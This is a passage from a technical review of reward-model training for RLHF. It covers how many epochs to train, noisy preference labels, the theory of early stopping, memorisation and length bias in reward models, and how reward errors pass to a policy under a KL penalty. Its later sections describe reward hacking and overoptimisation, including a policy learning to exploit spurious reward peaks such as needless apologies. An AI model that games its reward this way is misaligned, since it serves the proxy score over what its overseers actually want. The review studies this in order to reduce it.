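
where α is the step size with constant factors absorbed into it.

Suppose arm 1 has beaten arm 2 in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and lost its only comparison with arm 3. The net counts (wins minus losses) are 731 − 269 − 1 = 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3. One update ranks arm 1 first by a wide margin, even though it lost to arm 3. An arm with few comparisons cannot have a large net count, so early stopping favours arms that have won many more comparisons than they have lost.

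The same rule can also get the ranking wrong. Suppose A beats C in 60 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 9 of 10. The net counts are +20 for A and +8 for B, so one update ranks A above B, but only because A took part in more comparisons. Full fitting ranks B higher, with a margin over C of log(9/1) = 2.197, against log(60/40) = 0.405 for A. B is probably the better answer. If its true chance of beating C were only 60%, it would win nine or more comparisons out of ten less than 5% of the time.

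More training corrects this quickly. With a learning rate of 1 and every update using the whole dataset, B moves ahead of A at the fifth update. At the same learning rate, arm 3 in the earlier example needs about 600 updates to overtake arm 1. In these two examples, at least, a wide range of stopping points avoids both undertraining and harmful overfitting.

Zhu and colleagues use the one-update result to explain why one or two epochs work well in practice, but an epoch can contain many updates. The InstructGPT reward model received about 520 in its single epoch, and its predictions were no longer all equal after the first. The theorem is also of little use for a dataset in which each answer appears only once, because every net count is then +1 or −1. It does show that stopping early can give less weight to limited evidence, but not whether a developer should stop after one epoch or two.

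### When answers share features

The bandit model leaves out generalisation, the main reason for using a neural network. In a table of scores, a comparison between two arms directly changes only their two scores, and an answer missing from the training data has no score. A reward model can score new answers because similar texts have similar internal representations. For the same reason, an update on one pair also changes the scores of many other answers.

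For a neural reward model, the gradient for one pair is

(σ(m) − 1) · ∇[r(preferred) − r(other)],

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to all the weights. The first factor is the one derived above. The second determines how the weights move, and through them which other answers gain or lose.

Features shared across pairs can have the same effect as repeated labels on one pair. Suppose 100 prompts each have one labelled pair, and the only difference that matters is that one answer is direct and the other evasive. If 60 labels favour the direct answer and the model can use only this feature, the best margin is 0.405, the same as if 100 people had labelled one pair with the same split. The margin goes to infinity only if the model can also find something in each text that distinguishes it from the other 99, and a network with billions of weights usually can.

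The second factor also gives some pairs larger updates than others. *When Distance Distracts* shows that it tends to grow with the distance between the model's representations of the two answers. If one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies, the representations are far apart and the update is large. If two programs differ only by one bug, the update is small even when the model ranks them wrongly. Among the categories of the original RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. After a single pass, the margins between very different answers may therefore be wide enough while subtle pairs are still undertrained.

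Neural reward models overfit even when the only fault in the data is randomness in the labels. Zhu and colleagues took pairs from a public dataset of human preferences and replaced the labels with random draws from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. Overfitting began after one to two epochs, and accuracy dropped significantly. On a second dataset, which consisted of summaries, there was no significant drop. The timing may not carry over to human labels at lower learning rates, because the labels were simulated and the learning rate was 10⁻⁵, within the range where other teams had reported harm from a second epoch.

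### Theory of early stopping with noisy labels

Several theorems deal with models that do share features. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, studied a linear classifier on two overlapping clouds of points, with a fixed share of the labels replaced at random. They proved that the classifier first learns the true boundary, improving even on points with wrong labels, and later memorises the wrong labels.

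The factor σ(m) − 1 explains the switch. Suppose that in 100 similar pairs, 80 labels match the majority opinion and 20 are the opposite. At a margin of 0, each pair contributes a gradient of size 0.5, so the 80 contribute 40 in total and the 20 contribute 10 in the opposite direction. At a margin of 3 in favour of the majority's answer, the 80 contribute only 3.8 and the 20 contribute 19. The two sides balance at a margin of log(80/20) = 1.39, where the model's confidence is 80%. After that, the model can lower its training loss only by learning something specific to individual pairs. The proof by Liu, Razavian and colleagues relies on a large number of dimensions for this step, so that there are enough directions unrelated to the true boundary to fit the exceptions.

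Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a comparable result for a small neural network with one hidden layer. The inputs form clusters, and all points in a cluster have the same true label. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, the network predicts every true label if training stops early enough and no more than a quarter of the labels in each cluster are wrong. To fit the wrong labels, the weights have to move far from their starting values. This agrees with Malik and colleagues' sweep, in which the scores followed the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs more closely than the number of epochs alone. But the theorem uses squared loss, and it doesn't cover a pair on which people split 60 to 40, because the 40% minority exceeds the limit of a quarter.

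*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies the setting closest to a reward model. Its labels are random draws from a logistic model, P(y = 1) = σ(w · x). If x is the difference between the features of two answers and w holds the weights of the reward model's last layer, then w · x is the margin and this is the Bradley-Terry model. There are at least as many feature dimensions as training examples, so the model can fit every label, including those where the less likely outcome was drawn.

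Wu and colleagues proved three things about this setting:

- With the right stopping time, the expected loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the dataset grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.
- If training never stops, the expected loss goes to infinity and the probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount.
- In a broad class of these problems, accuracy suffers as well. Any model that fits all n training labels has an error rate above the minimum by at least a constant divided by √(log n). To halve this bound, a dataset of 1,000 examples would have to grow to a trillion.

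The third result goes further than the photograph experiment, where accuracy kept improving as the loss rose. The photograph labels were mostly correct, but preference labels contain a constant amount of noise, so accuracy may eventually fall as the loss rises.

In one of these theorems, training stops when the training loss first falls to the level that the true weights would give. Any closer fit has to come from noise. For the Reddit summaries, the labellers' 72% agreement rate implies a level of about 0.45 if all pairs are equally contentious, or about 0.39 if some are unanimous and the rest are even splits. A reward model whose training loss on such data falls well below 0.39 is probably learning individual labels. In general the true weights are unknown, and Wu and colleagues say that their stopping rule is not a practical algorithm.

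They also relate early stopping to an ordinary penalty on the squared size of the weights. When the strength of the penalty is 1/(learning rate × number of updates), the two methods give weight vectors that differ in direction by at most 45 degrees. Doubling either the number of passes or the learning rate is then roughly like halving the penalty. The comparison requires a convex loss and weights that start at zero, and a fine-tuned language model has neither.

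These results about perfect fitting also require many feature dimensions. The final layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 4,096 features, far fewer than the 80,000 pairs in a typical preference dataset. Training only that layer could not fit arbitrary labels for all the pairs, so the results would not apply. They become relevant when the whole network is trained, but then the features change during training, which the theorems do not cover.

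Theoretical results are much more favourable to repetition when there are few dimensions and many examples. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses linear regression and finds that K passes over N examples are worth almost as much as one pass over K times as many fresh examples, as long as K is well below log N. For 80,000 pairs, log N is about 11, so a second pass would be worth nearly as much as a second dataset of the same size. Linear regression has a finite optimum here, though, and the analysis uses a lower learning rate when there are more passes. *SGD* (2021) analyses a procedure that sets aside half the data to choose the best pass, and guarantees only that the result will not be much worse than that of a single pass.

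*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, using the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. Its guarantee covers only a limited number of updates, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Over those updates, error on new pairs stays close to zero despite random label flips, provided the two kinds of example are well separated in the model's features and there is enough data. The amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of flipped labels. This factor is 16 times larger when 40% of labels are flipped than when 10% are.

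To test this, Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B for two epochs on model-written statements about an AI's behaviour, with up to half of the labels flipped. More labels could be flipped before accuracy fell for the behaviour whose examples were further apart in the model's features. Im and Li did not vary the number of epochs, so the experiment supports their account of separation but does not test when to stop training. In a test with 300,000 simulated comparisons, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that its scaling trend persisted even though 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons, which a second pass cannot provide because it repeats the same random draws.

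### Errors that do not average out

All of these results assume that label errors are random. Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting and overoptimisation to the variance of preference data, but acknowledge that bias may also contribute. Bias behaves differently because collecting more labels of the same kind reinforces the wrong answer.

One source of bias is the Bradley-Terry model itself. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, no set of scores can represent all three preferences. If the dataset contains only A–B and B–C pairs, the fitted scores put A ahead of C by 0.81 and predict that 69% of people prefer A, when only 40% do. If it contains only B–C and C–A pairs, the fitted scores put B first and A last. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the best-fitting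 scores depend on how the answers were sampled. Neither changing the number of passes nor collecting more labels for the same pairs removes this error.

Bias can also come from features that do predict the label. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) examines a reward model that relies on surface cues after training on Skywork's preference data. The cues correlate with the preferred answer in that dataset, so a model that learns them is not memorising noise. Because many pairs share these cues, the model can learn them early in training, along with real signs of quality. The theory of Li and colleagues assumes that wrong labels are a minority in every cluster. If most labels in a cluster favour the longer answer when the shorter one is better, early training will teach the model the wrong preference, and stopping early will not correct it.

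## What reward models memorise from preference data

The theorems above predict that a model increasingly memorises individual examples as training continues, but not which pairs a real reward model will memorise. Verhoeven and colleagues measured this on two datasets of human preferences.

### Measuring memorisation one pair at a time

High confidence on a training pair doesn't prove that the model has memorised it, because it might have predicted the label just as well without training on it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore use counterfactual memorisation, which compares reward models that trained on a pair with reward models that did not:

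memorisation = E[p(label) | pair in the training set] − E[p(label) | pair not in the training set].

Here p(label) is the probability that the reward model gives to the person's actual choice, and E is the average over many training runs. Three invented pairs show how the measure works:

| Pair | Average probability, pair in training set | Average probability, pair left out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
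| A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The reward models have memorised pair A. They predict B well without having trained on it, and they get C wrong whether or not they trained on it. B and C have the same memorisation score, so the study analyses both averages as well as the difference.

The PRISM dataset has 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who chatted with language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. In the first turn of a conversation, the answers came from a pool of 21 models. In later turns, the winning model wrote all the answers. The English part of the COMMUNITY dataset has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, who chose the best of four answers written by the same model.

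For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that each pair was in the training set of 20 models and missing from that of the other five. They kept all of one person's pairs together because otherwise a reward model could have learned that person's taste from their other choices.

To make so many runs practical, they used a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones (here 22.5 million, or 2% of the total). Earlier studies mostly found that models trained this way memorise less than fully fine-tuned models with the same performance, so fully trained reward models may memorise more than these did. As a check, the team repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, using fewer runs. The scores of individual pairs correlated strongly between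 the two model sizes. The larger model memorised slightly more but was hardly any better on unseen pairs.

### Steps in the training loss

Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models for three epochs to study memorisation beyond convergence, although held-out loss and accuracy were best after one. By the end of the third epoch, held-out accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. The InstructGPT team had reported only a worse held-out loss, not lower accuracy, after further passes over human labels.

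The training loss fell in steps, with a sharp drop at the start of each new epoch. During the first epoch, each pair is new to the model (although some of its answers may have appeared in other pairs), so the training loss is close to a held-out loss. By the start of the second epoch, the model has trained on every pair once, and the loss drops immediately because of that single exposure. This drop is evidence that one pass is enough to leave traces of individual pairs in the weights. Held-out accuracy was highest at that point, so some memorisation is compatible with good ranking.

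The gradient norm rose sharply at the same boundaries. This is less expected, because a lower loss means that the factor 1 − σ(margin) has shrunk for most pairs. Presumably the margins had become more sensitive to changes in the weights, or the gradients of different pairs cancelled each other less within a batch. Five PRISM runs that continued to ten epochs showed the same general pattern. Verhoeven and colleagues take it as a sign that the model had memorised all its training pairs. This is a little too strong, because their reward models still predicted some pairs badly after training on them.

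Most pairs had a high probability both in and out of the training set, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. To find out what sets those pairs apart, the team described each answer by 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it refuses the request, and added information about the users and models. They then trained small neural networks to predict a pair's scores from the differences between its two answers. These networks explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors, gave the average influence of each group of features:

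| Feature group | PRISM, in training set | PRISM, left out | COMMUNITY, in training set | COMMUNITY, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Who the user was | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

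The figures are not probabilities. A larger one means that the feature group shifts the prediction more, in either direction.

### Clear preferences

On PRISM, the further apart a user had rated two answers, the more confidently the reward model predicted the user's choice after training on that pair. On unseen pairs, the size of the gap had little effect on confidence, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. An ideal reward model would use general rules for clear cases and memorise only subtle or controversial ones. The actual models apparently widened the margins on clear cases instead, which always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss.

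Part of the PRISM result may come from the loss function, however. Following *Llama 2*, the team added a term that pushes the scores up to one point further apart when the user's ratings are further apart. For a pair with a score gap of 2, an extra point raises the factor that scales the update from 0.12 to 0.27, so the loss function itself makes the model train harder on the clear cases.

COMMUNITY had no such term, and strength of preference was still the best predictor of how well the model fitted its training pairs. But COMMUNITY also has no ratings, so the team estimated strength from prompts where several users had chosen between the same answers. If two users choose differently, no pair of scores can satisfy both, so the reward model can score one answer far above the other only where users agree. That alone would produce a strong relationship between strength and fit, even if the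 model had no tendency to memorise easy cases.

Some independent evidence suggests that reward models can learn the wrong things from clear cases. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a reward model trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences learned surface patterns as its training loss quickly fell to almost zero.

### Traces of how the data was collected

In PRISM, the feature most closely tied to memorisation was which of the 21 chat models had written each answer. The reward model's input didn't include this information, but each chat model has a recognisable style. The reward model learned which styles users tended to prefer, and its average scores ranked the 21 models much as the users' average ratings did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. It also memorised exceptions to these preferences. When an unpopular model's answer won, the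 reward model did badly on pairs that were new to it but much better on pairs it had trained on.

This shortcut works well on PRISM because the validation pairs come from the same 21 models as the training pairs. It doesn't help when one model wrote both answers, and the fit on those pairs was considerably worse, even in the training set. Those pairs are more relevant to best-of-N, where all the candidates come from the same policy.

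On COMMUNITY, where all the answers came from one model, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education than on training pairs from the same people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this. However, almost everyone in this group had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to bring in less educated people. Because education and recruitment round overlap almost completely, the study can't show whether the reward models memorised an accident of data collection or real preferences that most users did not share. If the preferences were real, that would be a reason to collect more data from such users.

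### Length, compliance and their exceptions

In both datasets, length and complexity influenced the reward models' predictions about twice as much on unseen pairs as on training pairs. Without a memory of the pair, the models relied more on a general rule that longer and more complex answers are better. They could predict the preferred answer without training on the pair when that answer was the longer one, but tended to predict it correctly only after training on the pair when it was the shorter one.

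Similarly, when the preferred answer did what the user asked and the other did not, the choice was easy to predict, whether or not the pair was in the training set. Preferences for refusals were much harder to predict. On PRISM, the reward models had to memorise many of the cases where users preferred an answer with a disclaimer, and also the rare cases where they preferred an answer in a language other than English.

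The rules did not always favour flattery. In both datasets, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs where only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing of the question without challenging it.

Verhoeven and colleagues also looked for features they hadn't chosen in advance, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses each pair into a few active features. A language model then described what each feature seemed to represent. On PRISM, pairs that the reward models predicted well in both conditions tended to have long, neutral, compliant answers. The most strongly memorised pairs often had a very short preferred answer, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling scores in both conditions often concerned controversial political topics, where the better answer depends on the user's views. The features found in COMMUNITY were much harder to tell apart.

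All of these measurements were made after the third epoch, so they don't show which epoch produced the effects. The loss steps suggest that memorisation begins in the first epoch, and the model could easily have learned general rules such as "longer is better" by then, since so many pairs support them. The theory of noisy labels suggests that it learns exceptions later. Computing the same scores after each epoch would test this. The scores are also noisy, because the average for unseen pairs comes from only five runs. The analysis of features shows only associations.

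### Length over five epochs

*A Long Way to Go* trained reward models with 7 billion parameters for five epochs and recorded every pair's margin from the second epoch onwards, instead of comparing runs with and without individual pairs. It used three datasets: WebGPT (19,600 pairs with human labels), Stack (100,000 pairs of technical answers, labelled by their upvotes) and RLCD (40,000 conversations, where a model was instructed to write both the better and worse answers).

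Even after several passes, the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers stayed close to zero for most training pairs, so the reward models had learned little about them. Where the difference was large, the models had usually scored the longer answer higher, both when this matched the label and when it contradicted a label they had trained on several times.

These results help to explain why held-out accuracy did not drop significantly in five epochs. A reward model that had memorised its training pairs would have given most of them large positive margins. These models apparently memorised much less than those of Verhoeven and colleagues, so there was less memorisation to harm their ranking. Both teams used LoRA, so that does not explain the difference, but their datasets, model sizes and measures differed. An average over epochs two to five gives less weight to whatever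 the model learned last.

The reward models favoured longer answers much more strongly than the data justified. Always choosing the longer answer would match 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, 59.6% of the Stack labels and 63.1% of the RLCD labels. Yet among eight answers generated for the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

The researchers then tried to remove the preference by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often:

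| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, all pairs | Length correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the length correlation but left the reward model barely better than chance. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the smaller training set, but length evidently accounted for much of what this reward model had learned. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Adding pairs that contrasted an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt worked better, lowering the length correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The extra pairs encouraged the model to learn whether an answer is relevant.

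### When mislabelled pairs are learned

Experiments on small classifiers usually find that networks learn the wrong labels last, as the theory predicts. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained small networks with up to 80% of the labels corrupted. With 40% corrupted, the networks still predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples at epoch 5. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorisation began around epoch 10. In *Planning to Learn* (2026), the probability a network gave to wrong labels on handwritten digits fell early in training and then rose until the end.

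Networks can also learn wrong labels faster than correct ones early in training. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found this with both modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Its experiments used the whole training set for each update, whereas reward models train on small batches, so the result may not apply to them. The epoch numbers don't carry over either, because a reward model starts from a trained language model and may need only one pass through the data to reach its best accuracy.

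The most direct evidence for preference pairs comes from *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the loss of each pair over several epochs on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Most pairs soon had a low loss, but others kept a high loss or fluctuated from epoch to epoch. In one high-loss pair, a new cat owner asked what the cat would need, and the label favoured the reply "What do you want to know?" over a detailed answer.

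In another experiment, Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels at random. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under an ordinary reward model, 78% had flipped labels, so the model had fitted most of the wrong labels less well than the correct ones. The wrong labels still reduced its accuracy on unseen HH-RLHF pairs, from 68.1% without the flips to 60.0%.

A high loss doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The cat example also ranks a short answer above a long one, so a reward model that favours length would have a high loss on it even if the label were right. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the connection between high loss and wrong labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Different runs learned the pairs in a similar order. The pairs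 learned late hurt the policy, but flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. Larger models could also use more of the difficult pairs, which suggests that many of them were correctly labelled.

However, flipping 40% of the labels also corrupts any that were correct. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would correct 10% of the dataset and corrupt 30%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* flipped only the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength, and this did improve the reward model. The two results are compatible if wrong labels are concentrated among the very hardest pairs.

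The same ambiguity affects estimates of how many labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software to flag suspicious labels, which made up 39% of HH-RLHF but only 3.6% of HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset. Such software relies on a model's predictions, so it also flags correct labels that the model predicts poorly.

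Pan and colleagues argue that standard training inevitably makes a reward model memorise wrong labels, but their theorem alone does not establish this. They prove that if a label is wrong with probability ρ, the expected loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss on the correct label plus ρ times the loss on the wrong one. As with the earlier 60–40 split, minimising this loss still gives the right ranking as long as wrong labels are in the minority.

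Reward models can also learn a good deal from very noisy data over several epochs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for five epochs on HelpSteer2, using a loss designed for graded preferences. With half the labels replaced at random, the model still scored 0.757 on the original RewardBench, compared with 0.843 without added noise and 0.532 when all the labels were random. The experiment did not vary the number of epochs, so fewer might have given a better result.

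The *Command A* report, by contrast, attributes the collapse of its reward models on a second epoch to memorisation. The first stage of its final recipe used a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, twice the highest rate in the RewardBench 2 sweep, although its batches of 1,024 meant far fewer updates per epoch. If the collapse happened at a similar learning rate, the size of the updates may explain it better than the second pass does.

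## How reward model errors reach the policy

A reward model that has memorised individual labels scores some answers too high or too low. The harm depends on how strongly the policy responds to differences in score, which an exact formula describes for a policy trained with a KL penalty.

### The policy that a KL penalty allows

PPO with a KL penalty tries to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence between the policy π and the starting policy π₀. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the policy that achieves the maximum:

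π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π*.

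For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels out, so the optimal policy multiplies their starting odds by e^(margin/β). With β = 1, a margin of 0.8 multiplies the odds in favour of the better-scoring answer by 2.2. With the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the factor is e^16, or almost nine million. Real training runs stop long before that, so the formula describes only the direction of training.

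The score enters the formula only as r/β, so multiplying every score by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c. If all margins triple and β stays at 0.05, the optimal policy is the same as it would be with the old scores and a β of about 0.017. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the scores and β by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. So if extra passes widen the margins, a developer who keeps the usual β unintentionally weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

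Normalising the reward model's scores prevents a uniform change in their scale from altering the balance between the scores and the KL penalty. The developer must divide the scores by their standard deviation on the starting policy's answers before subtracting the penalty. Dividing the combined reward afterwards would scale both parts equally and leave their balance unchanged.

Best-of-N needs no such correction, since only ranking errors affect it.

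### Does the spread of scores grow with more passes?

Direct measurements are scarce, and the clearest comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, which tracked the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model during training on the human labels of HH-RLHF. The scores jumped near the end of each epoch, at about 5,000 and 10,000 updates, while the training loss fell. But the difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers stayed about the same.

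The logistic loss predicts that margins widen, which is a different effect from this one. If all the scores for a prompt rise by the same amount, the increase cancels against the normalising constant Z(x) and the optimal policy stays the same. The training loss depends only on the training margins, so some of them must have changed, but an average difference may not show this. The report also doesn't specify which pairs the measured difference covers.

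Some margins are already wide after a single pass. The same report averaged the margins of ten reward models trained on the same pairs in different orders. For a pair in which one reply refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied one, the average margin was 9.16, or 99.99% confidence. Training on one pair once could hardly produce so wide a margin, so the confidence presumably comes from features that the pair shares with many others.

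Other evidence is indirect. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces overoptimisation mainly to the internal vectors from which the last layer computes the score. Bradley-Terry training makes their lengths vary too much, and a longer vector can produce a more extreme score. *When Distance Distracts* found that the distances between the vectors of paired answers drift during training. Neither finding separates the effect of a second pass from the effect of a longer first pass.

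There is better evidence that the size of the scores matters once PPO begins. *PEBS* (2026) proposes a correction that rescales scores separately for each human rater. In a PPO test on PRISM, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy reached a KL divergence of 1 from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. The correction leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged, so accuracy can't explain the difference. However, the correction varies from rater to rater, so the test does not isolate the effect of widening all margins.

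### Three answers and two reward models

An example shows how errors of scale and errors of ranking combine. A prompt has three possible answers. Answer A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have a true reward of 0, so the average true reward equals the probability of A. The starting policy gives each answer a probability of one third, so the average starts at 0.333.

An overfitted reward model gives A, B and C the scores 1, 0 and 5. Full fitting produced the same kind of mistake in the three-armed bandit, where the worthless arm had won its only comparison. A lightly fitted reward model gives them 0.5, −0.5 and 0, roughly the proportions produced by a single update in the bandit.

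With the overfitted scores and β = 1, the three numerators are proportional to e^1 = 2.72, e^0 = 1 and e^5 = 148.4. The optimal policy gives A probability 2.72/152.1 = 0.018 and C probability 0.976. The average score rises from 2 to 4.9, while the true reward falls almost to zero.

| Scores for A, B and C | β | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 0.333 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.51 |
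| 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 1, 0, 5 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1, 0, 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.99 |

The lightly fitted scores change the policy too little at β = 1, but reducing β to 0.2 fixes that. With the overfitted scores, raising β to 5 limits the damage, but no value of β makes the policy better than it was at the start. The last two rows show that exaggerated margins help in this example as long as the ranking is right, because they move the policy further towards A.

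When β is large, the change in true reward is approximately

Cov(score, true reward) / β,

where Cov is the covariance over the starting policy's answers. It is 0.167 for the lightly fitted scores and −0.333 for the overfitted ones. A wider spread of scores makes the policy move faster, and the sign of the covariance determines whether it moves in the right direction.

Normalising the scores helps only partly. If both sets have a standard deviation of 1, the true reward at β = 1 is 0.72 with the lightly fitted scores and 0.125 with the overfitted ones. C still has the highest score, and the policy still moves towards it.

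Best-of-4 gives a true reward of 0.80 with the lightly fitted scores and 0.19 with the overfitted ones. It would also give 0.19 if C's score were 1.01 instead of 5, because C would still win whenever it appeared among the four samples. The KL-penalised policy would do much better in that case, with a true reward of 0.42 at β = 1. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so exaggerating a wrong response's lead does no extra harm, but a slight lead does as much harm as a large one. It therefore isn't always the safer method.

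### Why held-out accuracy can miss the fault

If the reward model ranked the overrated arm above the best one in the bandit, held-out accuracy would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points, but the policy could choose that arm every time.

The same can happen with a rare feature of the text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers contains a needless apology, which adds 5 points to the score, and the answers are otherwise equally good. With β = 1, the optimal policy apologises in 13% of its answers. If further training raises the bonus to 10 points, it apologises in 96%. Only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs include an apology, and doubling the bonus changes none of their rankings, so held-out accuracy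 stays the same.

Best-of-N with a small N is much less exposed to such rare errors. A set of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of including an apology, compared with 63% for a set of 1,000.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that overconfidence on noisy preference data creates peaks in the reward that a policy can easily exploit. Extra passes over noisy labels could plausibly create more of these peaks or make them higher.

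Validation pairs can also differ systematically from what the policy writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this difference using true rewards from ArmoRM, the reward model that supplied most of Skywork's labels. They trained one reward model on answers from an existing dataset and another on answers written by their policy, Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model.

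| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on dataset answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset answers | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| The policy's answers | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who compares two reward models on dataset answers could choose the one that is worse at judging the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. Accuracy measured on the policy's answers also becomes outdated as training changes what the policy writes.

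Unsurprisingly, then, benchmark results predict the outcome of policy training poorly. *PEBS* cites rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.31 between the two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar gap for generative reward models. Models that reasoned before judging did better on validation tasks than those that answered directly, but their advantage shrank and often reversed during policy optimisation.

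### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a gold reward model, which stands in for human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

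The policy's movement can be measured by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward rises roughly in proportion to d. The closed-form policy explains why, at least for small movements. If V is the variance of the scores over the starting policy's answers and β is the KL penalty coefficient, the average score rises by about V/β and the KL divergence is about V/(2β²). Eliminating β gives a rise of about √(2V) · d.

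The gold score followed a different curve for each method:

- Best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constants a and b are positive and fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, a represents the benefit of optimisation and b represents the rate at which overoptimisation cancels it.

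For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times as large. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

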